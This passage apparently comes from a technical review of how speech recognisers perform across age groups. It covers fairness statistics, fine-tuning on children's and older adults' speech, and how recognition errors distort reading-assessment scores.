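All four systems did worst on people aged 31 to 45. Herron and colleagues find this kind of result suspicious, so they ran their own test with three other models: Whisper Medium, Wav2Vec 2.0 and a multilingual Meta model that its developers had trained further on Common Voice English.

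They removed recordings in which the voice was less than 10 decibels louder than the background. They also removed speakers whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the mean, since a few had average rates above 100%. They then compared each group's per-speaker average with the average for the whole corpus:

Relative error = 100 × (group's WER − corpus WER) / corpus WER

The 31-to-45 band again had the highest error rate. The researchers then compared only speakers with the same gender, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background but different ages. One such comparison might include only white women on low incomes whose first language is English. Across these matched comparisons, the differences between age bands disappeared, and so did the large gap between men and women.

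This is good evidence that the mix of speakers caused much of the gap, but weak evidence that age has no effect. Even if first language counts only as English or not, the four age bands, two genders, seven ethnic groups and three income levels make 336 combinations for 593 speakers. Many comparisons must involve very few people, so a small difference could easily be missed. Herron and colleagues acknowledge that the results were widely scattered. The same method can detect a large gap, though, since it found that the systems recognised Black speakers significantly worse and white speakers significantly better. The result also applies only to ages 18 to 65, the range the corpus covers.

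A single band's result can differ widely between evaluations. Whisper Small's error rate on the 46-to-65 band is 5.1% in the table above but 12.8% in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, which found that Whisper did worst, and the Qwen3 models best, on this band. Different settings, or a few recordings on which Whisper got stuck repeating itself, might explain the discrepancy. While it remains unexplained, the contrast between Whisper and Qwen3 is less certain.

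### A model that allows for differences between speakers

Veliche and colleagues also analysed age with a method called mixed-effects Poisson regression, which *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* had introduced to this field. It predicts the number of errors in each recording:

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other traits

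Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the model multiplies a group's expected errors by a factor for each speaker. In a group with an error rate of 5%, a ten-word command should produce 0.5 errors on average. For a speaker who is 40% harder to recognise than others in the group, the expected number is 0.7. Actual counts vary around the expected number according to the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events.

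The speaker effect is a random effect, meaning the model treats the speakers as a sample from a larger population and estimates from the data how much people in that population differ.

Leaving out the speaker effect can produce many false findings. In another simulation, two groups of 100 speakers had equal accuracy on average, but individuals differed a good deal. The usual comparison found a significant difference in 42.6% of runs, and the mixed-effects model in 5.2%. The same problem appears in real data from LibriSpeech, where the usual comparison found significantly fewer errors for men than for women on the clean test set but significantly more on the harder one. The mixed-effects model found no significant difference on either set. Each set has 40 speakers or fewer.

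The table shows the larger video model's results for age. A ratio of 1.43 means the older group had 43% more errors per word. The 95% confidence interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the difference is not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Error ratio, older to younger | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18–22 and 23–30 | 1.18 | 0.98–1.41 |
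| 18–22 and 31–45 | 1.43 | 1.22–1.68 |
| 18–22 and 46–65 | 1.31 | 1.06–1.60 |
| 23–30 and 31–45 | 1.21 | 1.05–1.40 |
| 23–30 and 46–65 | 1.10 | 0.92–1.32 |
| 31–45 and 46–65 | 0.91 | 0.80–1.02 |

The two oldest bands don't differ significantly, which fits the claim about middle age. The model found significant differences between younger and older adults, but these don't necessarily contradict the matched test, because the model Veliche and colleagues describe includes only one trait at a time plus the speaker effect. It accounts for repeated recordings of the same person but not for differences in ethnicity or gender between the bands. Neither study reports a model of this corpus that includes all the traits together, which would be the natural next test.

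Narrower bands also mean more comparisons. Four bands make six pairs, as in the table, but ten bands make 45. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false finding, 45 comparisons will produce about two false findings on average. Lin and colleagues recommend a standard correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of reported differences that are false.

### Does the voice stay the same in middle age?

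Herron and colleagues cite a review by Rojas, Kefalianos and Vogel, *How does our voice change as we age?* (2020), as evidence that voices are stable in middle age. But the review covers only healthy adults over 50, so it can't show whether voices change between 30 and 50.

A much larger study, *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans* (Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues, 2023), measured the voices of 12,901 Icelanders aged 18 to 93. Men's pitch stayed at about 124 Hz until around 60, then rose by 0.6 Hz a year. Women's pitch fell by 0.8 Hz a year until around 60, from 223 Hz in their twenties to 197 Hz, then levelled off. Women's voices therefore change in middle age, but the drop is only about two semitones. That is much smaller than the difference between women and men, and recognisers can transcribe both sexes well.

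*VoxAging* (2025) also found changes in middle age. It tested software that checks whether two recordings are of the same person, and measured how accuracy fell as the time between the recordings grew. The decline was steepest for people aged 40 to 50. For those over 60, the error rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points over ten years. These results may not apply to transcription, because a voice can change enough to make the speaker harder to identify while the words remain just as clear.

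The Sonos corpus provides the strongest evidence against merging middle-aged bands. Sekkat and colleagues measured how often a voice assistant understood a music request exactly. Its odds of doing so rose steadily with age:

| Age | Odds compared with ages 17–28 | Approximate share understood exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 9–16 | 0.85 | 86% |
| 17–28 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 29–41 | 1.11 | 89% |
| 42–54 | 1.48 | 92% |
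| 55–100 | 1.70 | 93% |

The shares are estimates based on the odds and the overall rate of 89%. The age differences remained significant after the researchers allowed for dialect region. By the proposed check, the gap between the 29-to-41 and 42-to-54 bands means that the dataset is unbalanced. It might be, since the researchers recorded ethnicity for only 98 speakers. They also treated every recording as independent, which can make differences look more certain than they are.

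But older adults might also read requests more carefully or pronounce artists' names differently, and these would be real effects of age. A gap between middle-aged bands is therefore a good reason to look for an imbalance, but it doesn't prove there is one.

### How many speakers a band needs

The number of speakers needed depends on how much individuals differ and how small a gap the researcher wants to detect. Suppose that each of two bands has n speakers, and that speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of s. The average for one band then has a variance of s²/n, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2s²/n. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is the square root:

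Standard error = s × √(2/n)

A test counts a difference as significant if it is more than z_a standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly that size, the test will miss it half the time, so the gap has to be larger by another z_b standard errors. To detect a true gap of d reliably, the researcher therefore needs:

d = (z_a + z_b) × s × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = 2 × (z_a + z_b)² × s² / d²

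For the usual 5% chance of a false finding, z_a is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, z_b is 0.84. Herron and colleagues take s = 0.15 and d = 0.10 (ten percentage points) as typical, which gives 2 × 7.85 × 0.0225 / 0.01, or about 35 speakers per band. They call their test one-sided, meaning that it looks for a gap in only one direction, but 35 is the figure for a two-sided test. A one-sided test uses z_a = 1.645 and would need only about 28 speakers per band.

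Halving the gap to five points quadruples the number of speakers per band, to about 141. The number also rises quickly if speakers vary more, as very young children probably do. The last column shows this with an invented standard deviation of 0.25.

| Gap to detect | Speakers per band if s = 0.15 | Speakers per band if s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 98 |
| 5 points | 141 | 392 |
| 2 points | 883 | 2,453 |

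More recordings of each person can't replace more people. With m recordings per speaker, and a standard deviation of w between recordings of the same speaker, the variance of a band's average is:

(s² + w²/m) / n

Extra recordings shrink only w²/m, the uncertainty about each person's own error rate. They leave s², the differences between people, as it was. With an invented w of 0.30 and the same s of 0.15, detecting a ten-point gap takes the following numbers of speakers:

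| Recordings per speaker | Speakers per band |
|---|---|
| 1 | 177 |
| 10 | 49 |
| 45 (about the Fair-Speech average) | 38 |
| 193 (typical for an adult in Sonos) | 36 |
| Unlimited | 35 |

The first ten recordings from each speaker help a great deal, but going from 45 to 193 reduces the number of speakers needed in each band by only two. Money for more recordings is usually better spent on recording new people.

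### Alternatives to equal bands

| Approach | What it needs | Privacy cost | Evidence in speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal bands | Enough speakers in each narrow band | Highest for the very old | Indirect only |
| A curve fitted to age | Each speaker's age in years | High if the ages are public | None yet, but used for voice pitch |
| Per-speaker averages with confidence intervals | A code linking each person's recordings | Little, since many corpora already publish one | Simulations show the value of allowing for speakers |
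| Exact ages under controlled access | Staff, user agreements and secure storage | Lower than publishing ages, but a leak would reveal them | None yet |

Voice researchers already use age bands of unequal width. *Acoustic Characteristics of the Voice for Brazilian Portuguese Speakers* divided 526 recordings of people aged 5 to 93 into bands of one to three years up to age 18, and mostly ten years after that. Its last band, 70 to 93, is much too broad. Rojas and colleagues found that people aged 80 to 89 had higher-pitched voices than those aged 60 to 69, and less steady voices than those aged 70 to 79.

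A corpus could instead use two-year bands from 3 to 12, one band each for 13 to 17, 18 to 59 and 60 to 74, five-year bands from 75 to 89, and one band for 90 and over. With 35 speakers in each, these 12 bands would need 420 people. Equal five-year bands from 3 to 92 would need 630, and would still put three-year-olds with seven-year-olds.

The evidence for narrow bands is stronger for children than for older people, because children's error rates fall steeply between about five and ten. It is uncertain at what age narrow bands should start for older people, because Wang and colleagues found a rise in errors after 85 but had very little speech from that age group. Recruitment is also hard. A sample of 35 people over 90 would be more than three times the number of speakers in their nineties in Common Voice English. Narrow bands in such a small group also make speakers easier to identify.

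The arguments for merging bands apply to analysis, not to recording, because researchers can merge narrow bands if they have too few speakers but can't split a broad one later. Sekkat and colleagues, who used five broad bands, suggest narrower ones in future for children too young to read and for elderly adults.

If a corpus includes exact ages, researchers can replace the age-group effect in the regression with a smooth curve. The estimate for seven-year-olds then also draws on the results for six- and eight-year-olds, so the study doesn't need 35 speakers of every age. The curve has to be able to bend, because a straight line would misrepresent patterns like the one Gisladottir and colleagues found in men's pitch, which stays level for decades and then rises.

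Curves are least reliable at the ends of the age range. The 95% confidence interval for men's pitch was 1.2 Hz wide before 60 and almost 17 Hz wide at 90. Software can also draw a curve through ages with no speakers, so a chart should show the number of speakers at each age.

Reporting per-speaker averages with confidence intervals is the easiest improvement, because it works with existing bands. A common method is the bootstrap, which *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) applies to whole speakers. The program draws speakers at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of results. Lin and colleagues recommend the same approach.

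Resampling individual recordings instead of speakers treats each recording as independent. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* does this for its confidence intervals, which are therefore probably too narrow. Resampling speakers also fails for very small groups. If an age band contains one person, every draw selects that person and the interval has zero width. A report should therefore also give the number of speakers in each band.

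Datasets could release exact ages under controlled access. Fair-Speech publishes only age bands, but its terms show how such access might work. According to Veliche and colleagues, users may measure accuracy by age or ethnicity but may not build models that predict these traits. Meta identifies speakers by number and had people flag personal information in the recordings. It also left out residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington, presumably because those states have laws on biometric data.

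A corpus maker could go further and keep the exact ages private. Researchers would send in the number of errors in each recording, and the corpus maker would fit the curve and return only the result. This would protect speakers better than a user agreement alone, but the corpus maker would need staff to do it for as long as researchers used the corpus.

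## Does adding speech from the missing age groups close the gap?

Adding children's speech to the training data can halve a recogniser's errors on children, but accuracy remains far lower for three- and four-year-olds, and the gain is smaller on recordings from another source. For older adults, the few experiments have produced conflicting results.

These experiments also help show what causes the errors. A recogniser may do badly on an age group because it was trained on little of that group's speech, because the speech is harder to transcribe, or because the recordings are noisier. If missing data is the cause, training on speech from that group should reduce the errors, including on recordings from sources the system has never trained on.

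### Fine-tuning Whisper on children's speech

Jain, Barcovschi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Adaptation of Whisper models to child speech recognition*. They fine-tuned Whisper on 55 hours of science-tutor conversations from MyST, on 10 hours of British children's speech from the PFSTAR corpus, or on both. They then tested it on other parts of MyST and PFSTAR, and on CMU Kids, a corpus of American children reading sentences aloud that they did not use for fine-tuning. The table gives word error rates for Whisper Large V2, including on adults reading books aloud.

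| Test recordings | As released | After MyST | After PFSTAR | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyST | 25.0% | 12.3% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| PFSTAR | 73.7% | 10.9% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| CMU Kids | 12.7% | 15.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% |
| Adults | 5.4% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

A shortage of children's speech in Whisper's training data may not fully explain the fall in its error rate from 73.7% to 2.9% on PFSTAR. Wav2Vec 2.0, trained only on adults' speech, had an error rate of 8.6% on the same recordings, so the children can't have been that hard to understand. Whisper was probably inventing words, since its smallest multilingual model had an error rate of 159.6%, which is impossible without many insertions. The medium-sized model had an error rate of 81.0% in its multilingual version and 35.3% in its English-only version, so some of the errors may have come from Whisper guessing the wrong language. Fine-tuning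 on American children's speech removed most of these errors before the model had trained on any British children.

The last few points of improvement on PFSTAR are also hard to interpret because the training and test recordings come from the same small corpus. Children in read corpora often share prompts, so a fine-tuned model may have already trained on the words in the test. Jain and colleagues describe their split in hours and don't say whether any child appears in both sets.

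CMU Kids is the better test because none of it was in the training data, and every fine-tuned Whisper model did worse on it than the original. Jain and colleagues suggest that the corpus may be noisy and that its speech may resemble adult speech. Either could explain a lack of improvement, but not why the error rate rose by two to four points. The models had probably adapted to the recordings and transcription style of the other two corpora.

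Later summaries are more optimistic. Holmes (2025), in *How Speech Recognition Systems Struggle with Children's Voices*, estimates that fine-tuning halves the gap between children and adults, from 22 points to 11. The supporting table shows error on CMU Kids falling from 7% to 2%, which contradicts the 2023 results. It credits its figures to Jain and colleagues' 2023 paper but includes Swedish, Italian, German and Chinese children, whom that paper didn't test. The figures may come from a follow-up, *Exploring Native and Non-Native English Child Speech Recognition With Whisper* (2024), which reports error rates 29% to 89% lower than earlier benchmarks after fine-tuning on a tenth of each non-native corpus. Training on part of a corpus gives a model an advantage on the rest, so these gains don't show how well it would do on children recorded elsewhere.

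Other studies found smaller gains, even when the training and test speech came from the same corpus. The Learning Agency's *Finetuning ASR Models for Child Voices* reports that fine-tuning Whisper cut errors by 12% to 30% on held-out parts of the two datasets it used. *Kid-Whisper* (2023) reports a reduction of 4% to 5% from fine-tuning on MyST.

### Do the gains follow the ages in the training data?

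If the errors come from ages missing from the training data, fine-tuning should help most at the ages it adds. Zeisler's (2024) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reducing Bias in State-of-the-Art ASR Systems for Child Speech*, gives some evidence on this. Zeisler fine-tuned Whisper Large V3 separately on Icelandic, German, Dutch and Flemish children, using 2.5 to 10 hours of speech for each group. The training sets had nobody aged 12 or over, but the Icelandic, Dutch and Flemish test sets did.

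| Age | In the training data? | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Yes | −16.2% |
| 6–8 | Yes | −19.1% |
| 9–11 | Yes | −13.6% |
| 12 and over | No | −8.4% |

Errors fell about twice as much for the age groups in the training data as for the teenagers, who were not in it, as expected if missing data explains the gap. But recognition improved for the teenagers too, so part of the gain is unrelated to age and may come from the model adapting to each corpus. The comparison is also uneven because the children aged 3 to 5 were all German and the teenagers were not.

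The German results also show that plenty of training speech in a language doesn't make up for other difficulties. Whisper's original training data included 13,344 hours of German and 16 hours of Icelandic, yet its error rate before fine-tuning was 54.1% on the German children and 55.0% on the Icelandic ones. The German children were talking freely, and half of the eight in the test set were aged 3 to 5, while the Icelandic children were reading. Some of the German errors were text that Whisper made up, including one phrase it repeated 133 times.

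### The On Top of Pasketti challenge

A much larger experiment finished in April 2026. With support from the Gates Foundation, DrivenData, which runs data science competitions, assembled more than 515 hours of speech from American and other English-speaking children and invited anyone to build a recogniser from it. Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz, in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, describe the data as 560,000 utterances of read, prompted and spontaneous speech that annotators transcribed by hand. The aim was to transcribe what each child meant to say, leaving out hesitations and slips.

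The three best entries, all fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B recogniser, had word error rates of 19.4%, 19.5% and 19.8%. They made less than half as many errors as Whisper or the model from *Kid-Whisper*, so the *Kid-Whisper* model must have had an error rate of at least 39% on this test. Its fine-tuning on one corpus of American schoolchildren had clearly not prepared it for a wider range of children.

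Part of the winners' advantage comes from starting with a different model rather than from the extra speech. The first-place entrant, Kotaro Watanabe, published intermediate results that make it possible to roughly separate the two effects. The table gives word error rates on the competition's public test set and on its noisy classroom recordings. Parakeet is NVIDIA's recogniser.

| System | Public test set | Noisy classrooms |
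|---|---|---|
| Parakeet as released | 32.0% | 56.8% |
| Parakeet fine-tuned on the children's speech | 23.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR fine-tuned on the children's speech | 19.8% | 49.7% |
| Average of several fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR models | 18.9% | 48.4% |

Fine-tuning the same model on children's speech accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement on the public test set, and changing the model accounts for most of the rest. This split is approximate because there is no figure for Qwen3-ASR before fine-tuning. In noisy classrooms, fine-tuning Parakeet made almost no difference, and even the best result has one error for every two words.

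Gains on familiar recordings were again a poor predictor of gains on new ones. ZFTurbo reports in *Qwen3 ASR Children Words* that one entry had an error rate of 10.1% on the entrant's own validation recordings but 20.4% on the competition's hidden test set. The third-place entrant also found a large difference between validation and test results.

DrivenData then retrained the winning approaches on more data and released the results as open models. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* reports word model error rates of 31% at ages 3 to 4, 11% at 5 to 7, 10% at 8 to 11 and 5% from age 12. Flasterstein and colleagues take 8% as the usual rate for adults, so the rates for schoolchildren are now close to it. The figure for the oldest group is less informative because its recordings contain isolated speech sounds rather than ordinary talk.

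Training the competition's best entries took one or two days and an estimated $50 to $250 of computing, so nearly all the cost of improving recognition for children is in collecting and transcribing their speech. Flasterstein and colleagues conclude that more recordings of younger children, certain dialects and noisy settings are probably the most direct way to improve recognition further, but the competition didn't test this.

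### Adapters for each age group

*Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition* (Li, 2026) uses the competition's data to test whether a recogniser performs better when given the child's age. The training set has 288 hours of speech from 2,993 children, and none of the 250 children in the test set appear in it.

The method relies on adapters, which are small sets of new weights inserted into an existing network. Parakeet's encoder has 24 layers, and each layer represents a moment of sound as a list of 1,024 numbers, h. An adapter after the layer changes this list slightly:

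new h = h + W_up × φ(W_down × LN(h))

LN rescales the numbers, W_down compresses them to a much shorter list, φ applies a simple nonlinear function, and W_up expands the list to 1,024 again. The network adds the result to h as a correction. Training changes only W_up and W_down, so the original recogniser remains intact.

The age label comes in as follows:

1. Li trains one adapter per layer on all the children's speech. This shared child adapter compresses the list to 128 numbers.
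2. Li freezes the shared adapter and trains four smaller ones on top of it, which compress the list to 32 numbers. Each learns from only one group: ages 3 to 4 (with children of unknown age), 5 to 7, 8 to 11, or 12 and over.
3. When a new recording arrives, the child's age group determines which of the four adapters the system uses.
4. If the age is unknown, a small network estimates it from the sound. The system can then use the adapter for the likeliest group, or combine the two likeliest, weighted by their probabilities.

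The shared adapter, which uses no age labels, produced nearly all the improvement, reducing the overall word error rate from 23.8% to 12.5%. Results marked "about" in the table are calculated from the averages that Li reports.

| Age | Children in training | Hours in training | WER before | WER with shared adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 200 | 27 | 58.2% | about 37% |
| 5–7 | 1,629 | 72 | 34.2% | 14.9% |
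| 8–11 | 1,012 | 180 | 14.7% | about 8.5% |
| 12 and over | 148 | 6 | 41.1% | 4.8% |

The oldest group has the least training speech but the lowest error rate after adaptation. These children said only single words, so six hours of speech were enough for the model to learn the task. The amount of speech from an age group therefore doesn't determine its error rate by itself.

Adding the four age-specific adapters reduced the overall error rate from 12.5% to 12.3%. The improvement is statistically significant and appears in all four groups, but it is only two fewer errors per thousand words. Estimated ages worked nearly as well as real ones, with error rates of 12.3% to 12.4%, although the estimate was right for only 74.3% of recordings. Most wrong estimates placed the speaker in a neighbouring group.

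A second adapter with no age information raised the error rate to 13.1%, so the gain doesn't come from the extra weights alone. A single adapter that received the age as an extra input had an error rate of 12.6% or 12.7%, slightly worse than the shared adapter alone.

Li compared four age groups with no grouping and didn't try narrower groups, so the study can't show whether two-year bands would help more. It also can't show that the small gain is due to age, because the groups contain different kinds of recording. The adapter for the oldest children, for instance, may have adapted to single words. Li makes the same point and calls for tests that separate age from task.

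### Synthetic speech for older adults

Developers who can't record enough older people can try to generate their speech. Lee and colleagues did this for English speakers aged 70 and over from Common Voice, and for the 104 Korean speakers in VOTE400's read recordings, whom they describe as 75 or over. They used a language model, GPT-5, to rewrite the transcript of each real recording as a sentence that older people often use. A speech synthesiser then read the new sentence in the voice of one of eight older speakers. They fine-tuned Whisper on both the real and synthetic recordings.

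The table gives Whisper Large V3's word error rates for English and character error rates for Korean. The simplest alternative, SpecAugment, hides parts of the real recordings during training and adds no new speech.

| Method | English, 70 and over | Korean, 75 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| SpecAugment | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Synthetic speech, sentences not rewritten | 3.1% | 4.5% |
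| Synthetic speech, sentences rewritten for older speakers | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Rewritten sentences and SpecAugment | 2.1% | 2.7% |

Errors fell by about half in both languages, but the evidence is limited. The English test set has only 299 clips, about half an hour of speech. If the clips average ten words, the improvement in English is about 60 fewer word errors. Lee and colleagues don't report keeping the speakers in the training and test sets separate, and with only 104 Korean speakers, many people were probably in both. They also didn't test younger adults, so it isn't clear that the method helps older speakers in particular.

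It is also unclear why sentences written for older people should help. Common Voice volunteers read sentences that the site supplies, so people in their seventies read much the same material as everyone else. The language model tended towards clichés such as "Back in my day" and replaced mentions of children with grandchildren. Any more varied text might have worked as well.

### A general model against one for older Dutch speakers

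Fine-tuning on older people can also make recognition worse. van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025), in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, recorded ten people aged 65 and over as they talked to a chatbot about mobility, wellbeing and other health topics. The participants came from the volunteer panel of a geriatric clinic in Leiden. The researchers tested eight recognisers on these conversations, and on 200 Common Voice clips of Dutch speakers aged 60 and over. One of the eight was a Whisper model from Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025), in *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, who had fine-tuned it on older Dutch speakers in the JASMIN corpus. These are the word error rates for six of the recognisers:

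| System | Chatbot conversations | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large V3 | 6% | 3% |
| Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | 9% | 4% |
| Whisper Large V2 | 10% | 4% |
| Whisper Medium | 11% | 6% |
| Whisper fine-tuned on older Dutch speakers | 14% | 7% |
| Whisper Small | 17% | 10% |

The fine-tuned model is about as large as Whisper Large V2 and V3 but did worse than both, on conversation and on read speech. JASMIN includes older people talking to a machine, so its speech should have been a good match for the chatbot. As with CMU Kids, the most likely reason is that the model adapted to one corpus and lost some of its general ability.

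The study is small, with 199 short segments totalling 11 minutes. It also favours Whisper Large V3, because the researchers drafted the transcripts with that model and then corrected them by hand. Any error or spelling choice they overlooked would count as correct for Large V3 and wrong for the others. This bias can't explain why Voxtral and Whisper Large V2 also beat the fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning helped with the older Mandarin speakers in WildElder. But the test recordings came from the same online video platforms as the training recordings, whereas the Dutch chatbot was a new setting. Fine-tuning therefore seems to work for older adults as it does for children, helping on recordings similar to the training data and sometimes making recognition worse on others.

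### The number of speakers and their ages

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between recording more people of any age and recording only the missing groups. Maison and Estève (2023) tested this choice on French in *Some voices are too common*. They took a Wav2Vec 2.0 model pretrained on 7,739 hours of French audio and fine-tuned copies of it on different selections from Common Voice. Each selection had 50,000 clips, about 71 hours, so only the mix of speakers changed.

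| Training selection | Speakers | WER, all test speakers | WER, test speakers aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 5,275 | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| Only people aged 50 and over | 510 | 14.6% | 14.5% |
| Equal mix of ages, with fewer from 70 up | 1,285 | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Only men | 598 | 14.1% | 13.4% |

Training only on older people made recognition of older people worse. Maison and Estève conclude that the number of speakers matters more than their demographic mix. A selection that included all 6,756 speakers in the training data lowered the overall error rate to 13.4%, and increasing the total to 9,500 speakers lowered it to 13.3%. Their results don't entirely fit this explanation, because the men-only selection had nearly as few speakers as the selection of older people but matched the random selection on older test speakers.

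The experiment is also a weak test of whether missing speech causes errors for older people, because the older speakers weren't at a disadvantage to begin with. With random training data, the model had a lower error rate on them (13.4%) than on teenagers and people in their twenties (16.1%). The older group also started at age 50, and only a tenth of the clips in the older selection came from people aged 70 or over. The result can't be applied to 85-year-olds or five-year-olds, whose voices differ much more from the training data.

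### Training without age labels

Researchers at Meta improved recognition for older adults without collecting any new speech or knowing anyone's age. In *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering* (Veliche and Fung, 2023), they cut 22,000 hours of public Facebook videos into ten-second pieces. A program for identifying speakers converted each piece into 192 numbers describing the voice. A standard clustering method then sorted the pieces into 50 groups of similar-sounding speech, without human labels.

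During training, the recogniser received the group number along with the audio, but in a tenth of cases the researchers replaced the number with "unknown". The finished system marks every recording "unknown", so it never has to analyse who is speaking.

The method lowered the word error rate for people aged 18 to 30 from 14.2% to 13.2% on Casual Conversations, Meta's collection of videos. The largest improvement was for people aged 66 to 85. Meta presents this as progress for an under-represented group without needing to collect training data from it.

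Age may not be the reason for the improvement. The groups of similar speech separated men from women most clearly and people of different ages only loosely. The error rate for men fell from 17.5% to 15.6%, while the change for women was too small to be significant. If most of the older speakers were men, some of the apparent gain for older people would reflect the gain for men. Nobody knows how many older people were in the Facebook videos either, so the method may have made better use of older voices that were already there. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the method works without them. Measuring the benefit still required a test set labelled with speakers' ages.

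### Accuracy on adults

Adding children's speech doesn't have to make a recogniser worse for adults. In Jain and colleagues' tests, Whisper Large V2's error rate on adult speech fell from 5.4% to between 4.8% and 5.1%. The error rate of one of the smaller English-only models rose from 6.2% to 6.5% after training on MyST alone.

Wav2Vec 2.0 lost accuracy on adults after fine-tuning on children's speech. The larger version's error rate on adults rose from 3.3% to 5.8% with both child corpora, and to 11.6% with only the ten hours of PFSTAR. Its developers had already fine-tuned it on adults reading books, which gave it an advantage on this test that the new training partly erased. It was still more accurate than Whisper on the MyST children, with an error rate of 7.4% against 13.3%.

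Adapters could avoid the problem because they leave the original weights unchanged, so a developer could switch the child adapter off whenever an adult is speaking. Li didn't test the adapted system on adults, and switching would require a reliable way to tell adults from teenagers.

### Missing data and other explanations

Missing data causes much of the accuracy gap for children aged about five to eleven. Li's shared adapter cut errors by more than half at ages 5 to 7 and by about two-fifths at ages 8 to 11 for children who were not in its training data. But the test children came from the same collections as the training children, so some of the gain must come from training on similar recordings.

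Model size matters less than training data for recognizing children's conversation. Moving from the small Whisper model to Large V2, which has about six times as many weights, lowered the error rate on MyST only from 26.2% to 25.0%, while fine-tuning on 55 hours of speech halved the error rate. Size helped more on CMU Kids, where the error rate fell from 18.5% to 12.7%. Size also matters for older speakers. In Lee and colleagues' Korean tests, the small Whisper model with synthetic speech still had a higher error rate than Large V3 without it.

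Poor recordings explain much of the error in classrooms, where fine-tuning Parakeet on children's speech had little effect. Some of the competition's winners mixed artificial classroom noise into their training data, which prepares a model for poor recordings rather than for children's voices. Adding recordings of children in quiet rooms wouldn't be enough to fix these errors.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that young children's speech is intrinsically more difficult to recognize. Human annotators' low error rate on WildASR, the benchmark from Tay and colleagues, counts against this, but that rate is an average over speakers of all ages. Li's training set had only 27 hours of speech from three- and four-year-olds, so the error rate of about 37% for that age group could reflect too little data, unclear speech or both.

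The evidence that missing data explains the gap is much weaker for older adults. General models trained on large amounts of varied speech already do well on many people in their fifties and sixties, and in the Dutch study the best of these models also did well on the clinic's volunteers. None of the fine-tuning experiments reports a gain specifically for people over 85, the group with the least speech in most corpora.

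## What do the errors cost children and older people?

A wrong word in a caption is often harmless, because the viewer can guess what the speaker said. Errors matter more when software acts on the transcript automatically, as reading tutors, voice assistants and voice-controlled programs do. Researchers have measured recognition errors in all three, but have rarely studied what happened to the child or older person afterwards, so most claims of harm are inferred from error rates.

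### How a recognition error becomes a reading mistake

A reading tutor compares the child's speech with a text that it already has. Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues (2026), in *KIRA*, describe a reading test for kindergarten to grade 2 that works in four steps:

1. A recogniser transcribes the child's reading.
2. A program finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the transcript and the passage, and marks those words as correct.
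3. It marks the remaining passage words as missing and the remaining transcript words as extra. A missing word next to an extra one counts as a single misread word.
4. The number of correct words gives the child's score.

If a child reads "the cat sat on the mat" correctly and the recogniser returns "map" for "mat", the tool reports a misread word, just as it would if the child had said "map". A recogniser can also hide a real mistake. The Learning Agency gives the example of a child who reads "sit" for "sat" and a recogniser that writes "sat" because that word fits the sentence.

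The usual measure of reading fluency is the number of words read correctly per minute. Suppose that in one minute a child reads C words correctly and M words wrongly. The recogniser mishears a share f of the correct words, and writes the expected word for a share g of the wrong ones. The tool then reports:

Score = C × (1 − f) + M × g

The table shows two invented children who each read 60 words in a minute, with f at 10% and g at 40%.

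| Reader | Words read correctly | Score reported | Words flagged as mistakes | Flagged words that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 57 | 52.5 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Struggling | 36 | 42.0 | 18.0 | 3.6 |

The recogniser's errors halve the measured difference between the two children, from 21 words to 10.5. They also make the feedback to the strong reader mostly wrong, since that child read three-quarters of the flagged words correctly.

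Real systems can be about this unreliable at finding individual mistakes. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) tested several ways of prompting Whisper. One caught 71% of the children's mistakes, but half of the words it flagged were not mistakes.

Dong and colleagues try to protect children from such errors. A second model transcribes individual speech sounds, and if it picks up some of a word's sounds but fewer than 60%, the tool leaves that word out of its pronunciation feedback. But if the model picks up none of the sounds, the tool records the word as skipped, even if the child said it very quietly. The check also doesn't seem to cover the ordinary transcript, which the tool uses for the fluency score.

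Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the recogniser on the science-tutor conversations in MyST and lowered its word error rate from 13.9% to 8.8% on other recordings from that corpus. But those children were in grades 3 to 5, while the tool is for children of about five to eight, whose speech is harder to recognise. The researchers have not yet tested the tool in classrooms.

Tests for beginning readers often use single words. *Examining decoding items using engine transcriptions and scoring in early literacy assessment* (Schultz, Young and colleagues, 2025) found that scoring the speech directly against a rubric seemed to work better than scoring a transcript. *An ASR-based tutor for learning to read* (2023), a study of a Dutch tutor for first-graders, also found isolated words hard to judge, although an earlier trial of the tutor suggested that pupils' reading had improved.

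### Reading tools already in schools

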